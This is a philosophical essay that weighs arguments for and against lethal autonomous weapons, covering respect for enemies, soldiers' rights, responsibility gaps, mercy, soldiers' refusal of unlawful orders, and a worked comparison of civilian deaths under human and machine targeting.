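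Purves and colleagues use two imagined soldiers to argue that the reasons for killing matter as well as the results. One is a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He follows every rule and kills only lawful targets, but he does it out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who also follows the rules but doesn't care about the harm he does. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even though the results are the same as a decent soldier's. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. Real armies do contain some sociopaths because it is hard to screen them out, but Purves and colleagues see a large difference between tolerating a few and adopting a policy of fighting with them.

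Two of the three philosophers who raised this objection later acknowledged an awkward reply to it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) point out that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, someone who cared about motives ought to welcome the machines. So the racist doesn't help the case against them, since what is wrong with him is a motive that no machine could have. Only the sociopath helps that case, and it is unclear how much of our unease about him comes from doubting that he will keep following the rules.

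Heller's reply applies here too. If the machine is an instrument, the reasons that matter are those of the commander who uses it, and those may be excellent. Purves and colleagues disagree because they think an autonomous weapon itself chooses whom to kill. They accept that this creates a serious moral objection to a landmine improved with sensors that can tell a soldier from a child. The objection doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, since only the improved one chooses its victims, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that sparing the child may well outweigh the objection. Even so, it is hard to believe that giving a mine the ability to spare children introduces any new reason against using it. The objection looks weaker in this example than in the case of the sociopath.

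Whether the frightened soldier kills for a right reason depends on what counts as one. Staying alive is a respectable motive, and it may be enough if the man he shoots is a fighter who is shooting at him. But a soldier who fires from fear alone would also have fired at a hunter. So even when the killing is lawful, he isn't responding to the fact that makes it lawful.

The argument also offers little to people who are killed by mistake. The soldier at the checkpoint who had been warned of a bomb acted for good reasons when he shot the plumber. Those reasons matter a great deal to how we judge him, but they don't help the plumber. The argument applies most naturally to a correct killing, where only the killer's motive is left to criticise.

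### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) tried to explain why so many people find killer robots disturbing. He began with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 claim that whatever we do to a person intentionally must be aimed at him "as a subject", in a way that he could recognise. On this view, soldiers must maintain a kind of personal relationship even with the people they are trying to kill. They do this by asking whether a man is a fighter, because in asking they accept that he might have had a right to be left alone. When a machine picks the target, that relationship seems to be missing, since in some sense nobody decided whether the man should live or die.

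Sparrow acknowledges that we could equally well see the robot as a tool, with the relationship holding between the target and the officer who released it. The officer doesn't know whom the robot will kill, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a landmine kills whoever treads on it. Sparrow observes that people are also uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison might just make them more uneasy about those. But he allows that it may be unfair to reject autonomous weapons on this ground as long as the ethics of war tolerates the others.

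Sparrow falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. In the same way, he argues, shared understandings partly settle what counts as respecting an enemy. A public opinion survey had found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, which Sparrow takes to show that most people already regard killing by robot as treating the enemy "like vermin". He admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might prefer, but he still thinks it strong enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons.

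Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response also titled *Robots and Respect*, call the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory", and suggest that using machines to spare civilians would be consistent with respect. Skerker and colleagues add that other weapons people call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, which a robot need not be. They also suspect that Sparrow missed Nagel's point. On their reading, Nagel cared about what makes someone a target. Attacking a man because he chose to become a combatant respects him, while attacking him for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place disrespects him. A machine able to tell combatants from civilians could follow that distinction.

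The appeal to convention also depends on public opinion. If the people surveyed were hostile because they expected robots to shoot the wrong targets, they were worried about accuracy, not respect. And if the public got used to the weapons, the disrespect would presumably fade along with the revulsion. Sparrow can say that the underlying duty of respect would remain, but that duty would no longer count against robots.

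The weaker version of the argument, which relies on convention, can at least distinguish a frightened soldier from a machine. By Nagel's test as Sparrow first applies it, the soldier may do no better than the machine, because he is not attending to the humanity of the man he shoots. The philosopher Daniel Lim, whom Heller quotes, doubts that killing to preserve oneself can respect the victim. But people generally accept a frightened soldier's shot as an ordinary part of war and don't see it as an insult.

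Sparrow treats civilians separately from enemies, and suggests that the standard for sparing them might be perfection. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't defend himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow thinks it is reasonable to expect people to comply perfectly even though they seldom do, and that the "merely statistical" discrimination of a robot may fall short of what we owe to non-combatants. He is right about negligence, but many mistaken killings involve none. The soldier who shot the plumber, for example, complied perfectly. An army that sends out careful soldiers, knowing that some of them will make such mistakes, relies on statistics as much as an army that sends out robots.

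### What soldiers give up to one another

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow that something is wrong when a robot kills a soldier, but they locate the wrong in the soldier's rights:

1. Killing a soldier wrongs him unless he has given up his right not to be attacked by whoever kills him.
2. Soldiers on opposing sides have given up that right to each other.
3. One can give up a right only to someone capable of bearing duties.
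4. A machine cannot bear duties, because it cannot appreciate the value of a human life.
5. An officer's permission to kill the enemy does not allow him to hand the killing over to something that could never have received that permission.
6. So an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if the law allows an attack on them.

Premise 2 describes a hypothetical agreement in which each soldier becomes a target and in return gets permission to fight. Skerker and colleagues model soldiers as if they had made this agreement because soldiers on both sides serve institutions that protect people's rights, and there is no authority above states to rule on whose war is just. This is a version of what philosophers call the moral equality of combatants, which is controversial. Someone who thinks that a soldier defending his country has given up nothing to its invaders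 will reject the argument here. Skerker and colleagues don't expect to persuade such people. They want to explain why many find killing by robot grotesque, and they take no position on whether the objection outweighs the good that the machines might do.

The support for premise 4 is an account of how a person comes to see what a life is worth. He knows he will die, and he has commitments that he chose and has suffered for. From this he can grasp that the stranger in front of him also has only one life and cares about it as much. On this account, a machine could follow the rule against shooting the wounded, but it would have nothing of its own to reason from and could not tell a moral rule from a rule of small-boat navigation.

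They defend premise 5 with comparisons from civilian life. A client who lets her tax accountant see her financial papers doesn't entitle him to send them to another firm. A business executive can't pass his negotiating authority to his seven-year-old daughter.

This argument handles the frightened soldier better than the others do. Skerker and colleagues say that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, not whether someone exercises it. A terrified man who thinks only of survival can therefore bear duties, and so can a missile officer in a submarine who never sees what his missile does. But they exclude child soldiers, trained dogs, people suffering from violent hallucinations and sociopaths who enjoy killing. This has the odd implication that whether a dead fighter was wronged can depend on the psychology of the stranger who shot him. Heller's recruit, after 36 hours without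 sleep, might also be close to exclusion, since one of the capacities they list is being largely able to control one's impulses.

The most serious objection is a dilemma, which Skerker and colleagues credit to a referee. Either the machine is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, in which case it is just a weapon and the officer does the killing, or it is sophisticated enough to follow them, in which case it must be a moral agent to whom soldiers could give up their rights after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple machines, which is a large concession because it probably covers the Harpy and many other weapons already in service.

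Their reply about sophisticated machines is that following the rules well takes several abilities, only some of which involve moral agency. A soldier may break the rules through an empirical mistake, such as taking a camera for a gun, or a practical one, such as reacting a moment too late. He may also know all the facts and weigh them wrongly, which is a moral mistake. A machine could follow the rules better than he does simply by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, without understanding morality at all.

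That seems correct, and it shows that a very accurate machine need not be a moral agent. But it doesn't show that the machine is more than a very good tool. Skerker and colleagues need it to be too independent for the officer to count as the one who targets the enemy, but not independent enough to receive permission to do so itself. Their reply to another critic, Michael Robillard, makes this harder to maintain. Robillard had argued that the machine merely carries out conditional orders from its designers, who are therefore responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have no reciprocal relationship with designers, only with "the agents who decide to use those weapon systems". Otherwise, they say, soldiers threatened by an aircraft could kill a retired engineer who had worked on its design 30 years earlier. But the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon is someone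 who decides to use it. He can bear duties, and he is someone to whom the enemy has given up his right. Similarly, the accountant's client can object if he shows her papers to another firm, but she has much less to complain about if he puts the figures through a program.

Skerker and colleagues extend the argument to civilians whose own army fights for them. These civilians can't reasonably demand that no foreign civilian ever die, so the authors model them as accepting the risk of unintended death in a proportionate attack. On this model, they accept that risk only from people who will weigh their lives with "appropriate reluctance". If a machine and a commander set the same limit on civilian deaths and then attacked, the authors hold that the two attacks would not be the same action.

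Civilians mistaken for fighters, however, never gave up their right not to be targeted, whether by a human or a machine, so a mistaken killing infringes it in either case. On this argument, machine A in the worked example wrongs all 90 of the fighters it attacks, while the soldier wrongs none of his 80. But A's 18 mistaken killings infringe the victims' rights in the same way as the soldier's 45 do. The argument therefore gives enemy soldiers a reason to want a human to decide, but it gives no such reason to the civilians most at risk from that human's mistakes.

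### Harm by something that has no duties

Those civilians are more central to an argument that the philosopher Linda Eggert, one of the critics Heller quotes, developed in 2023. My right not to be harmed by you normally goes with your duty not to harm me, and you violate the right by breaching the duty. A machine has no duties, so if it kills an innocent woman, has anyone violated her right to life? In most cases some human has, perhaps a careless designer or a reckless commander. Eggert is concerned with cases, if there are any, in which the machine acts so independently that nobody can trace the death to a human's breach of duty.

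Eggert considers three ways of making sense of such a death. The first is to call it bad luck, as if lightning or a shark had killed the woman. Eggert finds this inadequate because someone with a right not to be harmed should have a claim to redress when she is harmed, and nobody owes redress for lightning. The second is to hold, as the philosopher Judith Thomson does, that a right can be violated without any responsible agent. But then a falling boulder could violate rights, which is hard to accept because nothing can require a boulder to behave differently. The third is to program machines to act as though they had duties. Eggert compares such a machine to the man in John Searle's thought experiment, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. The machine might likewise always do the right thing without recognising it as right.

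It would lack what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, which includes noticing what is morally important in a situation, being able to reason about it when no rule quite fits, and caring whether one gets it right. Eggert thinks that some decisions *should* be difficult, and that a person who finds them difficult is responding properly to what is at stake. She leaves open where moral receptiveness matters. Sorting recycling doesn't require it, but we may want it in a judge who passes sentence, and it is likely to matter most when someone justifiably sacrifices an innocent person. In war, that would include the commander who destroys the ammunition depot knowing that he will probably kill the watchman.

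Heller's reply about who decides works best against the puzzle about rights. If the machine only carries out a commander's intentions, the duty that counts is his duty not to kill the innocent woman, and he can breach it with an autonomous weapon as well as with a rifle. Only a machine far more independent than Heller thinks any machine is could cause a death that nobody could trace to him. The reply is weaker against the idea of moral receptiveness, because a commander may be receptive when he approves a rule but have no chance to use that receptiveness when the machine later applies the rule to a case he didn't imagine.

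Eggert's puzzle is about innocent people, so unlike the argument from soldiers' rights, it applies to mistaken killings. It applies to fewer correct killings, since she excepts people who have made themselves liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat in war. As far as rights are concerned, the frightened soldier is not a problem for it, because he still has duties even if he shows no moral receptiveness while firing. If he shoots the farmer in a panic, he breaches a duty to her, and her family can hold it against him. If a machine shoots her, her family must first find the person who sent it and then show that sending it breached his duty to her.

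## Answering for a killing, showing mercy and refusing to fire

The farmer's family might trace the machine that killed her to the officer who sent it and find that he had done nothing wrong. She would then have died unjustly with nobody to blame. Philosophers call such a case, if it can occur, a *responsibility gap*, and some think it rules out autonomous weapons however competent they become. Others who want humans to make the decision point out that soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, or refuse orders to kill. An accuracy score doesn't reflect who answers for a death, and it counts mercy as an error.

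### Who answers for the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that, for reasons of its own, bombs soldiers who have plainly surrendered, an act that would get a human soldier charged with a war crime. The designers built it to make its own choices, so it seems wrong to blame them for what it chose. The commander sent it on the mission but did not choose the massacre and could not have predicted it. Blaming the machine is pointless, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

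His argument assumes that when an agent acts for its own ends, nobody else is responsible for what it does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that this has never been true in war. Soldiers kill for a political community and under the direction of commanders, so they always share responsibility with others. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and three comrades planned and carried out the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had waived his criminal record to recruit him. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he stayed on duty. Schieman thinks Green deserves full blame, and that his commanders also deserve some because they should have known he was unfit to carry a weapon.

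The law similarly judges commanders by what they should have known, under a rule named after the Japanese general Yamashita, whom the Americans executed after the Second World War for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman would apply this standard to machines. Naval officers were responsible for the CAPTOR mine, whatever its error rate, because they chose where and when to lay it. He adds that commanders should give a machine narrower permissions than its abilities seem to justify, much as the law does with teenagers, who can seem more mature than they are.

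Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, also denies that there is a moral gap, though he allows that there may be a legal one. He describes a drone strike in which a soldier reports a man digging, analysts study the video and judge correctly that he is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds them jointly responsible because they killed the man together. If a machine's behaviour is unpredictable, he says, the politicians and commanders who knew or should have known this and deployed it anyway are responsible for the harm that results. He still rejects weapons that no human can override, so he evidently doesn't think that finding someone responsible is enough to make a weapon acceptable.

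These replies work well against careless commanders, such as Green's superiors, who had ignored repeated warnings. They work less well in the case that worried Sparrow, where a commander ignores no warnings, tests a machine thoroughly and uses it only where it has proved reliable, yet it bombs surrendering soldiers. Schieman's answer to the complaint that blaming her would be unfair is "so much the worse for fairness". Armies may have good reasons to treat commanders that way, but Sparrow asked for someone who could *justly* be held responsible, and Schieman's answer doesn't identify such a person.

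Perhaps Sparrow asked for too much. When the soldier at the checkpoint killed the plumber after a credible warning, neither he nor his commander was at fault. Every war includes deaths like this. If a war can still be just, then a few blameless deaths don't by themselves make a weapon unacceptable, and some rate of malfunction may be tolerable. Sparrow could rightly answer that the soldier, unlike a weapon, could have been to blame, but the plumber's widow still has nobody to blame for his death.

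### Answering to someone

She does have someone who can tell her why he fired. This is closer to responsibility as *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) describes it. Schwarz traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and thinks it involves answering to the people an action affects, as human beings rather than data points. In her view, a decade of scholarship has not closed the responsibility gap, partly because so much of the work on "responsible AI" is only about whether a system meets its legal requirements. There does seem to be a difference between taking the blame for a death and answering to the bereaved, though the origin of a word can't show what we owe to anyone.

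The difference matters for a proposal in Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015) that a person could agree in advance to bear responsibility for whatever a machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. This would fill Sparrow's gap without a human making the decision, and he couldn't easily call it unfair, since the office-holder agreed to it. The office-holder could resign or go to prison. But she might have no idea why the machine mistook the farmer for a fighter, so she could give the family very little of what Schwarz has in mind.

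A soldier may not be able to explain much about why he killed someone. "I thought she had a rifle" might be all he knows. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from an American defence institute, notes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a machine can record what information it used and which options it rejected. He distinguishes this *traceability* from *accountability*, which requires a person who must answer for the outcome. Investigators can still use such a record to establish whether the commander should have known better.

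Filler thinks that any accountability gap results from an institution's choices, not from the technology. He compares the commander of an autonomous weapon to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew causes a collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act well without her. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also assigns responsibility through the chain of command. Filler worries that leaders will use the machine as a "moral car wash", telling themselves that the system certified the risk and that they didn't really choose to kill. An army could reduce this danger by naming one officer who must explain every death the machine causes and can withdraw it from use.

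Suppose an army has to choose between the soldier in the worked example, who kills 45 civilians and can answer for each of them, and machine A, which kills 18 under a commander who knows less about why. To justify choosing the soldier, his answerability would have to be worth 27 more deaths. Part of its value is practical, because people who expect to answer for their mistakes take more care, and armies learn from their explanations. But if the soldier makes more mistakes than the machine even though he expects to answer for them, the count of 45 already reflects those benefits. The remaining value is mostly the acknowledgement he can give to the bereaved. That has some value to them, but 27 of those families would not be bereaved if the army had used the machine.

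Filler wants the authority to kill to remain human, but he writes that a commander who knowingly picks a less discriminating human process over a more precise and tightly constrained machine accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". That criticism seems right to me only if the commander trusts the machine's figures.

A commander who doubts that the test results will apply in the next town has a better reason to prefer the soldier, but that reason is about accuracy.

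### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None*, the transcript of a public Carnegie Council talk, Paul Scharre describes a mission early in the war in Afghanistan. Scharre, who later worked on the Pentagon's guidelines for autonomous weapons, was in a Ranger sniper team watching for Taliban fighters near the Pakistani border. The team climbed a mountain at night and found at sunrise that there was little cover. A girl of about five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around them, looking at them. They heard the chirping of a radio, and later realised that she had been reporting their position. Soon after she left, some Taliban fighters arrived. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

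Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do next time. They thought they might catch the person, search for a radio and work out how long they had before the enemy came. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre says shooting her would have been legal, since the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants and she was taking part in the fighting by scouting for the enemy. This is his own reading, which a lawyer might dispute. He is sure it would have been wrong, because she was too young to know better and, he believes, had no wish to be part of the war.

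If Scharre is right about the law, the team's decision not to shoot the girl counts as a missed target in the worked example. It also had a bad consequence, since her report apparently brought the fighters. Yet few people would think better of the team if it had shot her. So a missed target isn't always a moral error, and the soldier may deserve credit for sparing some of the 20 fighters he left alone. Machine B, which attacked every lawful target, would have shot the girl, and doing so would have raised its accuracy.

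Scharre draws a stronger conclusion, that a machine programmed to comply with the law of war would have killed her. This doesn't follow, because the law would have permitted the attack but not required it. A machine that never fired at anyone would also comply. The machine would have killed her only if its programmers had also programmed it to attack every lawful target it found. They could instead have programmed it never to attack small children, and they probably would after hearing Scharre's story.

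The harder cases are those that no programmer has thought of. The Rangers didn't need a rule to see at once that shooting the girl with the goats was out of the question. They might have responded in the same way to an old man whose family the Taliban were holding hostage, or to a confused teenager carrying ammunition for his brother. A programmer could add each of these cases to the list, but only after somebody had noticed that it belonged there. But we can't tell from one story about a disciplined team how often soldiers notice such things, and a different team might have been more frightened.

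### Soldiers who say no

The Rangers had no orders to shoot the girl, but they could have refused such an order. Soldiers' ability to refuse limits what leaders can do with an army. A leader who wants a massacre needs people to carry it out, and any of them may object, delay, warn the victims or tell someone outside the unit. Miller stresses that even an operator who fires on a commander's orders freely chooses to pull the trigger, and ought not to if the attack would be unlawful. Much of this restraint on leaders would be invisible, because a commander who expects his soldiers to refuse may never give the order.

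The same independence can lead a soldier to expose crimes, though he may get little help. Justin Watt, a 22-year-old private in Green's platoon, pieced together from second-hand accounts what had happened to the al-Janabi family and reported it. As Schieman says, he risked his life, because he was serving in remote places alongside the armed men who had committed the murders. His battalion commander was annoyed by gaps in the first report and said Watt was lucky not to be charged with making false statements.

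Accuracy trials leave all this out because testers give soldiers and machines only lawful missions. A machine could outperform soldiers on every such mission and still be far more dangerous if used by someone who wanted to massacre a village.

Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that history gives reason to worry about this. Many of the worst atrocities were cold and systematic, although supporters of autonomous weapons such as Arkin tend to blame atrocities on anger and fear. In the Boer War, the British commander Kitchener organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and cleared civilians from the land. The Nazis sorted prisoners into categories marked by coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American leaders measured success by counting enemy bodies, which rewarded troops for killing anyone who might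 pass for an enemy.

Renic and Schwarz borrow three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part. *Authorisation* lets people leave the moral question to whoever gave the order. *Routinisation* breaks the killing into small tasks, so people have to make fewer decisions and focus on the details of their jobs. *Dehumanisation* makes the victims seem to fall outside morality. Renic and Schwarz see all three in the American drone programme, whose standards for choosing targets slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had to impose reforms to remind people that "this isn't target practice".

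Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would make each process worse, because operators defer to a computer they don't understand, their work is reduced to a procedure, and they see the target as a pattern in data. They do not claim that using these weapons is morally close to genocide, and they admit that humans are not a foolproof safeguard. But they argue that anyone who uses violence should be able to recognise when to relent and to act on it, an ability that humans often fail to use but machines lack altogether.

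The history supports their claim that the absence of anger is no protection. Its support for keeping human deciders is less clear, because humans did the killing in all these cases. Kitchener's soldiers and the guards in the camps could have refused, but not enough of them did. Still, Kelman's account suggests that governments had to work hard to get this cooperation, by giving the killing official approval, dividing it into routine jobs and persuading people that the victims didn't matter. With machines, a leader could skip most of that work and would need far fewer accomplices.

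Engineers might program weapons to reject unlawful targets, and the machines would not be subject to peer pressure or career worries. They might well be a better safeguard than soldiers against an unlawful order from a junior officer. But the government that orders a massacre may also control the software, and it can change a rule in thousands of machines at once, which it can't do with soldiers' consciences. The value of this safeguard therefore depends on whether someone outside the chain of command can protect the machines' rules from the people most likely to want them changed.

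Soldiers also need an opportunity to refuse, and the approver with 45 seconds for each target may say no but rarely knows enough to do so. An army might be able to keep the safeguard without having a soldier choose every target. It could require several people to agree before anyone released the machines, and give each of them the time and information to object. This would preserve some of the protection without the soldier's extra mistakes, though nobody on the spot could stop an attack once it had begun.

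### Compassion against fear and revenge

Heller (2023) argues that a lack of compassion doesn't make machines unfit for war, because soldiers' fear and desire for revenge outweigh their compassion, and compassion can itself lead to harm. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, in The Strategy Bridge, makes the same point as Arkin, that machines don't feel anger. The Army's survey in Iraq gives Heller some support. Nobody has counted how many people soldiers spare out of compassion and how many they kill out of fear or revenge, so Heller's claim that fear and revenge outweigh compassion is a judgement, though a plausible one for soldiers in long and brutal wars.

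His point about harm applies to the girl on the mountain. If the fighters she summoned had killed two Rangers, their families might have wished the team had been less gentle, although the team could have detained her without hurting her. An enemy who knows that soldiers won't shoot children also has a reason to send children. And compassion is often partial. A soldier's love for his friends can make him kind, but when one of them dies, it may also lead him to take revenge on the nearest villagers.

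But it may not be possible to remove the bad emotions without losing the judgement. *Applying AI on the Battlefield* (Reichberg and Syse, 2021) presents both the argument that emotions lead soldiers to judge badly and the reply that moral judgement depends on emotion. The Rangers' reaction to the girl illustrates the reply. They apparently felt that she was a child before they considered the law on scouts, and the feeling was a better guide than the law. Someone who felt nothing might have had to work out why she mattered, and could have got it wrong.

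Heller's comparison also leaves out a legal difference between revenge and mercy. The law forbids revenge killings but lets soldiers show mercy, so an army can use training and punishment to reduce revenge killings without giving up mercy. The ethics training in Iraq suggests that such efforts can help, though no training can remove the danger that frightens soldiers.

Mercy does little for civilians whom a soldier honestly mistakes for fighters. Renic and Schwarz cite the analyst Larry Lewis's finding that misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. A soldier who sometimes spares people he takes for fighters will save a few of these civilians by accident, but any count of his mistaken killings already reflects that benefit. In the worked example, the soldier missed 20 fighters and Machine A missed ten. Even on the generous assumption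 that all 20 owed their lives to his mercy, choosing him over the machine for that reason alone would save ten more enemy fighters but kill 27 more civilians.

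## How many mistaken deaths a human decider may cost

For every 1,000 people who come within range, an army that chooses the soldier over machine A kills 27 more civilians (45 instead of 18) and attacks ten fewer enemy fighters. The soldier correctly kills 80 fighters, so about one extra civilian dies for every three fighters who get the human decision that Heyns thought they were owed.

Respect, answerability and mercy may all be real reasons to want a human to decide, but they may still be too weak to justify 27 deaths.

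### How strong the reason would have to be

The reason might be absolute, meaning that no number of deaths outweighs it. The 27 deaths would then be a terrible loss but would not change who should decide. The same would be true of 297 deaths, the difference between the soldier and machine A in the town of 9,900 civilians. Heyns came close to this view when he opposed full autonomy even for a machine that could save many lives.

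People often defend absolute principles by distinguishing the harm we do from the harm we fail to prevent. A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient for organs that would save five others can say that disease killed the five. An army can't say this about the 27 civilians, because its own soldiers shoot them. It would have to argue that killing by machine is so much worse than killing by soldiers that any number of mistaken killings by soldiers is preferable, which is hard to believe when the victims are civilians either way.

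Alternatively, the reason might carry some weight but be outweighed if enough lives are at stake. Purves and colleagues treat their own objection this way when they say that sparing a child may outweigh what is wrong with a mine that chooses its victims. Anyone who takes this view should be able to say roughly how many deaths are too many. They might accept one extra death per 1,000 people observed, but not 27. Their choice between soldier and machine would also depend on how accurate each became. If better training cut the soldier's mistaken killings to 20, keeping him would mean two extra deaths. If the machine stopped killing civilians altogether, keeping the present soldier would mean 45.

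At its weakest, the reason to have a human decide only breaks ties. A human should decide if he and the machine would kill the same number of civilians, and otherwise the army should use whichever kills fewer. Here machine A would kill 27 fewer, so the army should use it. The tie-breaker could still matter in practice, because showing that two deciders differ takes a lot of evidence. Suppose testers show 100 civilians to each. On average the soldier will shoot five and the machine two, but in about one such test in six, the soldier will do at least as well as the machine by luck. A commander who accepts only the tie-breaker might reasonably keep letting soldiers decide until someone has run a larger test.

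### What the civilians would choose

Each civilian in the worked example has a one in 20 chance of being killed if the soldier decides, and a one in 50 chance if machine A does. Nobody knows beforehand which civilians will be mistaken for fighters. A civilian who knew only these figures would choose the machine, and her choice ought to count for a lot because she may die. The arguments from respect mostly protect fighters, but it is civilians who die from the soldier's extra mistakes.

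In *Robots and respect*, Jenkins and Purves suggest that using machines to spare civilians would be consistent with respect. This is a modest claim, because respect could allow the use of machines without requiring it.

The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that respecting people includes taking care not to kill them by mistake, which seems hard to deny. An army that knows a safer way to fight but rejects it for the sake of a principle makes civilians run a risk for that principle, whether or not they believe in it.

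But a civilian might have good reason to prefer the soldier, because their own risk can differ from the average. Suppose that 90 of the 900 civilians are shepherds who carry long staffs, and that machine A's 18 mistakes are all shepherds. Each shepherd then has a one in five chance of being killed by the machine, while the other 810 civilians are safe. If the soldier's mistakes fall evenly on everyone, the shepherds are four times safer with him. Soldiers' mistakes can fall unevenly too, as they did in Correll's experiments, so a shepherd can't choose between the deciders from the totals alone.

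She may also doubt that the army's figures will be accurate for her village, or fear what the government that owns the machines will do with them next. These are good reasons for caution because they are reasons to think machines will kill more people in the end. They don't show that she should accept a higher risk of death so that a human can decide.

### Bridges, medicines and driverless cars

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without relying on a count of lives saved. They accept that total welfare doesn't settle what is right in war, and ask how people should distribute the risk that a machine will fail.

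Simpson and Müller take their model from ordinary engineering. Engineers build a bridge to what they call a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable the bridge ought to be, given its cost, its usefulness, the harm if it fails and who would suffer that harm. The bridge might have to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to five tons and survive a moderate earthquake. If it collapses after the kind of heavy rain that comes only once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

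For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its tolerance level. Suppose an anti-malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient isn't enough to judge the drug, so regulators have to look at everyone who took it. Likewise, an investigator who found that machine A had killed a farmer would need to know how many farmers it had encountered without killing them.

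Simpson and Müller argue that some lethal malfunctions can be permissible if the weapon redistributes risk fairly, and they believe some weapons will meet this condition. Machine A seems a good candidate, because it reduces the danger to both civilians and soldiers. Machine B also protects soldiers, but it kills nine more civilians than the soldier would, so more civilians would die to keep the army safe. Asking about fairness has the advantage of distinguishing between the two machines, since both are more accurate than the soldier.

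One difficulty is who sets the tolerance level. Drivers crossing a bridge benefit from it and can usually complain to the government that inspects it. Civilians in an enemy town have no say in how reliable the attacking army's machines must be, and they may gain nothing from the attack. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what justifies imposing risk on people who neither consent nor benefit, but add that forbidding all such risks would rule out much of modern life. They want national governments and international bodies to regulate the weapons. Enemy civilians would still depend on strangers to protect them, as they already do, since they have no say in how much training the soldiers outside their town receive.

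Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to a more familiar technology, driverless cars. Both can malfunction or be hacked, and both have to interpret people who behave unpredictably, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. A car may have to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, and like a weapon, it can't choose for moral reasons. Yet most people look forward to driverless cars, partly because human error causes over 90% of traffic accidents. When a driverless car kills someone, philosophers tend to ask who is responsible and seldom conclude that nobody should build such cars.

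The comparison between autonomous weapons and driverless cars works well for mistaken killings. If driverless cars killed 18 pedestrians where human drivers would have killed 45, few people would insist on human drivers just so that a human made the mistakes. The comparison works less well for killings of legitimate targets, because cars are not built to kill people. Someone can consistently accept driverless cars and object to a machine selecting a human being as a target.

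Fighters also try to fool weapons, whereas pedestrians don't usually try to fool self-driving cars. Dombrovszki recognises that camouflage and deception are common in hostile settings, but he thinks they don't affect telling fighters from civilians, because everyone has an interest in keeping the two distinct. That is plausible for two armies in uniform, but it isn't true of guerrillas, who often survive by looking like civilians. He also thinks autonomous weapons would probably not endanger civilians because armies would use them only in militarised zones, but civilians live in many of those zones. He rightly admits that nobody yet knows whether either technology will save lives.

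### Fewer deaths per decision, more decisions

Machine A kills fewer civilians than the soldier for every 1,000 people observed, but an army may use it to observe far more people. If it observes five times as many people as the soldier, it will kill 90 civilians, twice his 45. Its total would exceed his if it observed more than two and a half times as many people.

Whether those 90 deaths count against the machine depends on what the army would have done without it. If soldiers would have watched the same 5,000 people, they would have killed 225 civilians, so using the machine saves 135. But perhaps the army would have watched only 1,000 of them and left the other 4,000 alone, because it had too few soldiers or did not want to risk them. In that case, 72 of the civilians the machine killed would otherwise have lived. The machine would also have killed 360 more fighters, and anyone defending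 its use would have to show that killing them justified the 72 civilian deaths.

The worry that AI will increase the number of attacks is realistic. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions reports that AI helped select targets for the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. Other reports described civilian casualties. An army can get much of this increase from systems that only propose targets, so requiring human approval doesn't by itself limit the number of attacks. A soldier who has to find each target himself does limit it, because he gets tired and can only be in one place.

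Leaders may also start wars they would otherwise have avoided if machines make fighting cheaper and spare their own soldiers. Dombrovszki borrows a reply from Strawser, who had defended remotely piloted drones against this objection. The reply is that cannon, steamships and nuclear weapons also gave one side a large advantage for a while, so anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for this reason ought to reject nearly all new weapons. This shows that the problem is old, but the extra wars would be no less deadly.

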